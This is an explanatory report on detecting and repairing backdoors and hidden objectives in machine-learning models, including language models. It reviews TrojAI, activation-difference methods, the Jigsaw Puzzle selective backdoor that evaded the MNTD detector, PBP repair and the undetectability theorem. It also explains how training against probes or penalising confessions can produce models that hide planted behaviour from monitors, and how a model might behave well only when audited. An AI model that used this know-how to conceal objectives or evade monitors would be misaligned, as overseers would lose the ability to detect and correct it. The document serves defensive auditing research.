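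### Substitutes for a collection of frontier models

Nobody has hundreds of clean frontier models to learn from, because only a few companies can train one and each run is expensive. TrojAI trained its models from scratch wherever it could, because this made the test harder and more realistic. But it built all its language-model rounds by fine-tuning existing models, since even the smaller language models took too much computing power to train from scratch.

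Labeling models as clean is also a problem. TrojAI knew which models were clean because it trained them under controlled conditions. A frontier developer can say that it did not plant anything, but it can't be sure that nobody slipped 250 poisoned documents into the web text it collected, or that training didn't produce an unintended objective.

An auditor therefore has to find a substitute. The best case is an attack that TrojAI was meant to address, in which somebody downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. The original is then an excellent reference, because the auditor needs to examine only what changed. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier. But the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, such as one from poisoned pretraining data, because subtracting one model from the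 other removes everything they share.

A developer can go further back, to checkpoints saved during training. If a behaviour appears at some point and then stays, a binary search over 1,000 checkpoints would find where it appeared in about ten steps. But each step requires a test for the behaviour, which an auditor searching for an unknown objective doesn't have. Checkpoints are more useful for explaining a behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

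Sibling models, which share an origin but had different later training, offer another comparison. Reese and colleagues describe a clean 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and two poisoned versions, one triggered by "thick" and the other by "seriously". They gave all three models five prompts containing each trigger. Each poisoned model paid more attention to its own trigger than either the clean model or the other poisoned model did. The comparison between the two poisoned models rules out the possibility that poisoning simply makes a model attend more to both words. But five prompts per trigger is a small test, and the researchers knew both triggers. Siblings from the same developer may also have learned from the same poisoned text.

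An auditor who has only the suspect model can try to make a reference from it. One of TrojAI's most successful methods for cases with little data trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect and tested statistically whether they differed from it. If the students see only ordinary inputs, they should copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The method is less promising for a hidden objective, which affects answers to ordinary inputs and so could pass to the students. Students can even pick up traits that are invisible in their training data. Researchers studying "subliminal learning" gave a model a liking for cats by training it only on sequences of numbers.

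### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the cat-loving model, among others, to test how much a comparison with the original reveals. The researchers assumed that they didn't know what the fine-tuning was for and had none of its data. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and examined only the first five tokens of each text. For each token position j, they calculated

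δⱼ = average over texts of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

where h is the activation halfway through the model's layers. They interpreted δ with two existing techniques. One inserts δ into the model in place of a token's activation and records which words the model then predicts. The other, steering, adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions.

In the cat-loving model, the top prediction was an arrow, which the prompt also used, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten, each with a probability below 2%. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about doubling your returns.

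They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The method requires the original model, but it needs no trigger or suspicious output, so it is one of the few that could give an auditor a lead from ordinary text alone.

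The researchers doubt that we can learn much about real audits from the result. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting to what all the examples in a narrow dataset have in common. If every document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its error with a slight, constant shift towards baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. When the researchers removed this shift, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on other text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the traces, although in some cases the model then learned its intended behaviour less well.

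Many of the models that researchers use to test auditing tools come from narrow fine-tuning. A tool that does well on them may be detecting the narrowness of the training rather than the planted behaviour, so it could fail on a model whose habits came from broad training. AuditBench may have less of this problem, at least for the models trained on conversations, because half of their conversations didn't show the planted behaviour. Traces of narrow training could still help against a real attacker who fine-tunes a public model carelessly, but an attacker could remove most of them by adding ordinary text to the training data.

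Another comparison, published by Aranguri and McGrath in 2025, exaggerates the difference between two models' predictions to bring out rare behaviours. Suppose the original model would issue a harmful command once in 3 million attempts and the fine-tuned one once in 300, or 10,000 times as often. Applying that change a second time would multiply the odds by another 10,000, so the exaggerated model would issue the command about 97% of the time. This could help with a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted using a rare string, since that backdoor was easy to miss even with the correct trigger. The auditor would still have to supply an input on which the two models' odds differ.

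### Detectors that fit the competition

A detector trained on a collection of models may learn the peculiarities of that collection. Reese and colleagues tested this by running detectors from each of three TrojAI image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other two. One team's August detectors did well on August models, but carried over only slightly to December models and did badly on February ones. The same team's February detectors also did well on August models and reasonably on December ones, so experience with more kinds of model seems to have helped. Another team's February detectors did well on February models but poorly on those from both earlier rounds.

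All three rounds used the same task. Most detectors couldn't run on other tasks, and the teams had to do significant work to move a method from, say, images to text.

The organisers kept some models hidden to check for overfitting. One team's first submission to the February round did badly. Its next three did very well on the models the organisers had released for training, but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the threshold for the round. An auditor with only the released models would have picked one of the three that did poorly on the hidden ones.

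A later analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in model architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is a problem for auditors who calibrate a detector on models they trained themselves, because a frontier developer's training settings will differ and are often secret.

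The classifiers can overfit too. TrojAI's network-traffic models read bytes that include hardware (MAC) and internet (IP) addresses. If the botnet traffic in the dataset came from particular machines, a classifier could learn to recognise the machines instead of the botnet. In March 2024, the organisers reran the round with the same data, architectures and poisoning methods, but gave every packet random addresses. Even clean models in the original round could have depended on a handful of bytes, much as a backdoored model does. A detector trained on those models could learn differences that would vanish in properly trained classifiers.

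TrojAI's inclusion rules also left out weak backdoors. In the question-answering round, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely its answers to triggered questions matched the planted ones. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors that did best on strong backdoors did not consistently lose more accuracy on the excluded models than other detectors. In the language-model round, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time, so an excluded backdoor could be almost as reliable as an official one. But at least one detector with a perfect official score did little better than guessing on the excluded models, so the official AUC could be a poor guide for auditing a model whose backdoor is slightly less reliable.

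### Clean models that look backdoored

Natural trojans can also cause false alarms, because a detector that searches for a trigger may find a weakness that nobody planted. TrojAI's researchers looked for natural trojans by listing the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had classified as backdoored. Over the first twelve rounds, they found 126 such models out of 1,730, or about 7%. The rate ranged from about 1% to 14% across rounds.

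The researchers then looked for what these models had in common. In the fifth round, half of the 36 came from a single dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used eleven datasets. In several rounds, the wrongly flagged models tended to have received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. Frontier developers also train their models to resist attacks, so their models could cause false alarms too. But many models with the same settings were not flagged, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the flagged models had real weaknesses or were just unlike the models the detectors had learned from.

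In one experiment, researchers searched for natural triggers in traffic-sign classifiers by optimising a patch on each image until the classifier misread the sign. They tried patches of different sizes in different places. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, sometimes worked too, but the strongest of them were all on backdoored models. Many of these were copies of the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on signs the attacker had targeted, 73% led to the same wrong label as the real trigger. Once the researchers removed such copies, clean and backdoored models looked about equally vulnerable, and none of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked.

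Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the competition's results. This is reasonable for that round, but the round was a poor test of whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms, because only one of its clean models was misclassified by most detectors. The gap between 80% and 100% is also less useful to an auditor who has to allow for weak backdoors.

The researchers also developed a way to measure natural weaknesses without searching for a trigger. They compare a model's error rate on examples of one class that have some incidental property with its error rate on the rest. If there are m errors in n images with the property and m′ in n′ without it, the score is

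z = (m/n − m′/n′) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n′) )

where p is the error rate for both groups together. For example, 40 errors in 200 morning images and 160 in 400 others give error rates of 20% and 40%, and z is −4.9. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance.

The researchers tried this on a classifier of satellite images. For images of military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning was very different from the rate at other times, with a score of −14.3. They tried hundreds of time windows and kept the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result, but this selection alone is very unlikely to produce a score that large. The method does not need a clean reference model, and an auditor of a language model could use it to compare error rates by date, language or apparent user. The auditor would need to know which answers were wrong and think of the properties to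 compare.

There is much less evidence about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues say very few studies exist, and their own experiments used planted triggers. The nearest equivalent is probably the random tokens that worked as jailbreaks in ToxScreen, which were common enough to hide a real trigger.

### What an alarm is worth

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. So 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, would have a backdoor. Of the 9,415 models that pass, 10 would have a backdoor, so a clean result reduces the risk from 1% to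 about 0.1%.

The next table keeps the same detector and changes how common backdoors are.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that an alarm is right | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows which row applies to frontier models. If backdoors are as rare as the lack of known cases suggests, nearly all alarms would be false, and an auditor would need other evidence before accusing a supplier. The clean results look reassuring mainly because the risk was low to begin with. They also depend on the detector catching 90% of real backdoors. If it caught only half, the risk after a clean result in the middle row would be 0.5%.

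Running a second detector can help if the two make different mistakes. Two independent detectors of this quality would both flag 81 of the 100 backdoored models and only about 25 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 77% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. TrojAI's results give some support to combining detectors. In one round, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on hidden models, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. But the clean models that at least half the teams flagged, including the cluster of grocery-review models, suggest that detectors often make the same mistakes. If so, a second alarm would add much less evidence than the calculation implies.

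The auditor also has to measure the false alarm rate, which requires clean models. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean models, an auditor would have to test 59 of them without a false alarm. To show a rate below 1%, the auditor would have to test 299. TrojAI had 252 clean models in its fifth round alone. The auditor of a frontier model might have two or three, and would have to rely on the developer's claim that they were clean.

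## Testing the method against an adversary who knows it

Clean models don't change in response to a detector, so an auditor can measure its false alarm rate once and rely on it for a while. Attackers, however, can adapt their backdoors to avoid the detector. Severi and colleagues' Combined trigger hid poisoned files from defences that searched the training data, but it left traces in the finished classifier. Yang and colleagues found those traces with MNTD, the detector trained on many small clean and backdoored models. Its AUC was 0.92 on decision-tree classifiers for Windows programs and 0.86 on neural networks for Android apps. They then designed Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor intended to avoid detectors of this kind, and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023.

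### A trigger that protects one family

Analysts group malicious programs into families, whose members resemble one another. The earlier backdoors protected any malicious file that carried the trigger, but a malware author has little reason to protect other people's programs. Jigsaw Puzzle protects only the attacker's own family:

F_b(triggered malware from the protected family) = benign  
F_b(triggered malware from any other family) = malicious

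The trigger worked on only some malware, whereas most existing defences assumed that a trigger works on every input, or at least on every input in a class. An auditor who added the right trigger to a random sample of malware could see the classifier catch most of it and conclude that the trigger did nothing.

Yang and colleagues used 149,534 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious apps from 400 families. The attacker controlled neither the training nor the labels, and supplied 100 harmless, correctly labelled apps, or 0.1% of the training set. In their first tests, the researchers edited the apps' feature vectors directly. Across the ten families they tried to protect, 74% to 98% of the protected family's triggered malware evaded detection, as did 9% to 66% of triggered malware from other families. The backdoor was therefore much more selective for some families than for others. The backdoored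 classifiers performed about as well as a clean one on ordinary apps.

### Four defences and what they missed

The researchers tested defences for each of the three detection tasks. Activation clustering checks the training data, Neural Cleanse and MNTD check the finished model, and STRIP checks each input as it arrives. STRIP mixes the input with each of 100 clean inputs and measures how much the classifier's predictions vary. A strong trigger should force the same prediction whatever the input is mixed with, so unusually consistent predictions suggest that the input contains one.

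All four detection methods failed against Jigsaw Puzzle. With its threshold set to reject 15% of clean inputs, STRIP missed 34% of inputs with a conventional trigger and 88–90% of those with a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger. Rejecting 15% of inputs at random would have missed 85%.

MNTD was the strongest of the four. To give it a fair chance, the researchers trained 4,608 reference models, half of them backdoored, and used query tuning, which adjusts MNTD's test inputs along with the detector. The table shows its AUC on models it wasn't trained on.

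| Backdoor | Where the trigger was | MNTD's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, protects all malware | Feature vectors | 0.96 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, three families | Feature vectors | 0.52–0.55 |
| Severi and colleagues' attack | Working apps | 0.86 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, three families | Working apps | 0.51–0.52 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, with MNTD given the list of features the attacker could use | Working apps | 0.48–0.52 |

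The slides for a talk by Yang and colleagues compare the AUC of 0.86 with the feature-vector results for Jigsaw Puzzle. It is fairer to compare the two attacks in working apps, where MNTD's AUC fell from 0.86 to about 0.52. Even giving MNTD the exact list of usable features, which a real defender wouldn't have, made no difference.

The selective trigger may not explain the whole drop. The older attack poisoned 4% of the training data, forty times as much as Jigsaw Puzzle, because at 0.1% it got only 34% of malware past the classifier. Yang and colleagues did not report how well MNTD detected the older attack at 0.1%. In the feature-vector tests, MNTD also missed a backdoor for a malware family called Cussul, although the backdoor's trigger let through 66% of other families' malware as well. That backdoor was barely selective, so the low poisoning rate probably helped to hide it. Yang and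 colleagues list the lower rate among their explanations, along with the wider choice of features for the trigger and the limited output a two-class classifier gives a detector.

### When the trigger had to survive in working apps

An attacker has to put the trigger into an app that still runs. Adding code to produce one feature often produces others, and these side effects can change which malware the trigger protects. The researchers found suitable code for only 2,171 of the classifier's 10,000 features.

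The backdoor stayed selective for six of the ten families. For the other four, it let through more than 92% of the protected family's malware, but also 88% to 99% of other families' malware. The attack still worked for those four, but it had become the conventional kind of backdoor it was meant to improve on. A revised version restored some selectivity for two of them.

The researchers ran MNTD on working apps from only three families, partly because it takes a long time to train and has to be trained separately for each family. All three were among the six families where the backdoor stayed selective. The evidence that Jigsaw Puzzle evades detection in real apps is therefore limited to those three families, and the tests don't show whether MNTD would catch the backdoor in the four families where it lost its selectivity.

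The attack also worked when the attacker knew less, with access to 30% of the training data and a trigger designed on a different type of model. This attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data and got at least 84% of the protected malware past the classifier. MNTD's average AUC was between 0.002 and 0.12, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An AUC of 0.002 means the detector nearly always ranked the backdoored models as less suspicious than the clean ones. Somebody who knew this could have reversed the ranking, but an auditor with one unlabelled model would have received a reassuring score.

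A defender could scan for a backdoor in each family separately, but the attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with different triggers. In their talk, Yang and colleagues also suggested collecting harmless apps only from reliable sources, which would make it harder for an attacker to supply poisoned files, whatever the trigger.

A language model could have a selective backdoor too. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tests each candidate trigger by putting it in front of ordinary questions. A trigger that worked only when the model was editing one company's payment software could look harmless in that test. Nobody tested this in the malware experiments, but the possibility is a reason to try candidate triggers on the tasks where an attack would do the most damage.

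### Repairing the model without finding the backdoor

In *PBP*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) replied with a repair method that does not require the defender to identify the trigger or even confirm that there is a backdoor. They started from the observation that, in a backdoored network, adding the trigger to malware shifted the activations of the neurons most involved in the backdoor, and the shift grew from layer to layer. The same trigger changed activations little in a clean network.

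The defender has no trigger with which to measure this shift. But many networks use batch normalisation, which stores the average and variance of each layer's activations during training. Those stored figures partly reflect the poisoned examples. PBP uses them in four steps:

1. Train a new network on a small clean dataset, and penalise it for having activation averages and variances that differ from the suspect's.
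2. Mark the weights that this training pushes hardest, as the likeliest to be involved in the backdoor.
3. Add random noise to the suspect network's weights.
4. Fine-tune the suspect on the clean data. In alternate rounds, reverse the direction of the updates to the marked weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a weight by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the error and η is the learning rate. In its reversed updates, PBP changes a marked weight by +ηg. If g is 0.5 and η is 0.1, an unmarked weight falls by 0.05 and a marked one rises by 0.05. This makes the marked weights worse at the task, and is meant to stop the network from relying on them for the backdoor while the other weights preserve its normal performance.

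The table shows the results against Jigsaw Puzzle, with clean data equal to 10% of the training set.

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success before repair | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy on clean apps, before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5% → 96.8% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6% → 96.9% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 4.7% | 98.6% → 96.6% |
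| 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6% → 96.9% |

PBP still worked with 1% of the training data, fewer than 1,000 apps. The clean data did not need to contain every malware family or match the original mix of harmless and malicious files, but it did need correct labels and no poison. Nguyen and colleagues assume the defender can ensure this.

Accuracy fell because the repaired network flagged more harmless apps. About 90% of the apps were harmless, so a drop of 1.8 percentage points means it wrongly flagged roughly another 2% of them. That is a lot for a security product. Joyce and colleagues set their classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files in total. Further training on the same clean data recovered 0.7 to 1.4 points of accuracy and left attack success at 8% or less.

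These results don't show that PBP repairs the version of Jigsaw Puzzle that evaded MNTD in working apps. Nguyen and colleagues edited feature vectors and protected one family, Kuguo, which was one of the four families for which the backdoor stopped being selective in working apps. They also poisoned at least 0.5% of the data, whereas Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1%. Their main experiments included no attacker who knew about PBP, so it has yet to undergo the kind of test that MNTD failed.

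PBP was less successful against Severi and colleagues' attack on Windows classifiers, where attack success fell from about 99% to between 15% and 18%. Even this result is hard to interpret, because a clean network already let through almost 90% of the triggered malware, so the trigger mostly worked as a disguise and hardly needed a backdoor. PBP must have made the network stricter than a clean one, which is useful but isn't the same as removing the backdoor.

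A repair method appeals to an auditor who can't detect the backdoor, but it needs more data for larger models. One per cent of a language model's training text can be billions of tokens, and the developer would have to know that none of it was poisoned. Language models also generally use a kind of normalisation that stores no running averages, so the first step of PBP would need a substitute.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

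Researchers could keep answering each new attack with a new defence, and each defence with a new attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no efficient defence can detect the backdoor. ARC discusses the paper's cryptographic construction in its analogy with deceptive alignment.

They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T satisfies

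| Pr[T flags the backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model] | ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The gap between how often such a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones can be above zero, but it must shrink extremely fast as the problem grows. Any efficient detector would then have an AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

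The proof covers different models depending on what the auditor can see.

| Auditor's access | Models covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send inputs and read outputs | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Has all the weights and the training data | Two types of network with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden groups in random graphs, are hard |

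Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions, and much of modern encryption would fail without the first. The more serious limits concern the models. In their result for any classifier, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone who reads the model's code and weights. An auditor with that access might notice the mechanism but, according to the proof, couldn't find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original.

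The result for auditors who have the weights is stronger but covers much simpler networks. In these networks, the hidden layer comes from random numbers, and training fits only the output. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an auditor who checked every training file would find nothing wrong. The customer could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers or verifying how the trainer generated them.

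Modern language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not cover an outsider who poisons documents, though the researchers suspect that poisoning would usually leave detectable traces. It also does not cover hidden objectives without a trigger.

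If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient method can detect every backdoor in every model. But an auditor can't cite the theorem as proof that a frontier model's backdoor would be impossible to find.

The run-time defence in the same work averages answers over small random changes to the input, so it protects only against triggers that alter the input by less than those changes. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that anybody can rewrite a neural network, by adding one layer, so that fine-tuning by gradient descent never changes it. A defender would probably notice that training had no effect. The proof doesn't cover methods like PBP, which add noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but it shows that fine-tuning alone can't guarantee that a backdoor is removed.

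### When training plays the attacker

Researchers have defeated internal monitors of language models by optimising the models against them. The models kept the unwanted behaviour, but the monitors no longer flagged it.

An attacker had to set up that optimisation, but an objective that emerges in training has no designer who studies the auditor's tools. Without pressure to hide the objective, the model may represent it where a probe can find it. In this respect, an emergent objective is easier to detect than Jigsaw Puzzle's backdoor, though it can become the harder one to detect if the developer uses the detector to decide how to train the model.

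Suppose a probe reads one activation, and later layers add that activation to a second one and act on the total. A model with a hidden objective has activations (4, 0), so the probe reads 4 and flags the model. The developer then adds the probe's reading to the training penalty. Training could remove the objective, giving (0, 0), or move the signal to the second activation, giving (0, 4). The probe reads 0 in both cases, but in the second the total is still 4 and the model behaves as before.

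Training against a probe does not inherently favor removing the objective over moving its signal to where the probe misses it. If the objective helps the model score well, as exploiting a flawed reward model would, removing it lowers the reward, but moving the signal does not. The developer would then have unintentionally trained the model to evade the probe.

The simplest way to detect a planted behaviour is to ask the model about it. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, but they still had the planted behaviours. A developer could accidentally produce the same result by penalising confessions of bad behaviour in the hope of removing the behaviour itself. Similarly, adversarial training taught some sleeper agents to recognise their triggers more precisely.

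A developer can select for models that pass the detector without making it part of the training penalty, by auditing a model, adjusting it after an alarm and auditing it again. The hypothetical detector described earlier misses one bad model in ten. If 10% of models are bad, 1.2% of those that pass a single audit are bad. That figure stays the same if the developer discards every flagged model and trains an unrelated one.

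The risk is higher if the developer keeps adjusting and re-auditing the flagged model. If the adjustments never remove the objective and each one gives a bad model a fresh 10% chance of passing, the model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing within ten audits. Nearly all clean models would pass too, so about 6.7% of released models would be bad, more than five times the earlier share. This case is pessimistic because real adjustments would sometimes remove the objective, but the developer wouldn't know how often.

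Developers therefore have to choose between using a detector to improve a model and using it to judge the model. Monitoring activations during training, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, keeps the detector useful as long as the readings don't influence the training. That is hard to sustain, because a developer who sees signs of concealment will want to change the training. Developers can at least record each change they make after an alarm, so that outside auditors know which detectors to trust less.

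A model might also adapt without the developer's help, by recognising an audit and behaving well during it. This is plausible because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal features that represent artificial scenarios. But controlling what a probe reads is harder than behaving well in a test, and the auditing games didn't test whether a model could do this deliberately.

### A protocol for testing an audit

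To learn how a method would perform against an adaptive attacker, an auditor needs to test it against opponents who try to beat it. The following protocol combines the useful parts of the malware experiments and the auditing games.

1. **Separate the teams.** One team builds the test models and another audits them, as in the auditing games. A third party keeps the answers and does the scoring.
2. **Keep the targets secret.** The auditors don't know how many models are clean, which behaviours to expect or whether there is a trigger. The set should include selective triggers, weak backdoors, objectives with no trigger, and clean models with harmless quirks, like the double negatives that misled the auditors in the sandbagging game.
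3. **Fix the rules beforehand.** The auditors write down their detectors, thresholds and what counts as an alarm before they see the models.
4. **Run a second round with informed builders.** The builders receive the detectors and the first round's results, then build new models designed to pass. They have to show that the planted behaviour still works, since a model that passes because it has lost the behaviour has beaten nothing.
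5. **Hold back some detectors.** A separate group develops at least one detector that neither the builders nor the developer's training process has used. If it catches models that passed the other detectors, the builders probably adapted to those particular tools. Once its results influence training, it no longer counts as held out.
6. **Report the worst case.** The auditors publish the result for each kind of target, and lead with the lowest.

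An average depends too much on which attacks the testers include. MNTD's AUC was 0.86 against Severi and colleagues' attack in working apps and about 0.52 against Jigsaw Puzzle. A test with nine attacks like the first and one like the second would average a respectable 0.83, but an attacker who knows the results would choose Jigsaw Puzzle.

A worst-case detection rate is reliable only if each category contains enough models. If a detector catches 80% of the models in each of ten categories, and the builders make only ten models per category, there is a 72% probability that it will catch six or fewer in at least one category by chance. The auditors should therefore retest the worst category with new models before they publish its detection rate as the detector's true worst case.

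Nobody can train dozens of frontier models for such an exercise, so the builders would mostly fine-tune copies of one. They should mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data to avoid the obvious traces that narrow training leaves. The worst case depends on how hard the builders tried, so the published result should include their working hours, their access to the detectors and the number of models they discarded before finding ones that passed.
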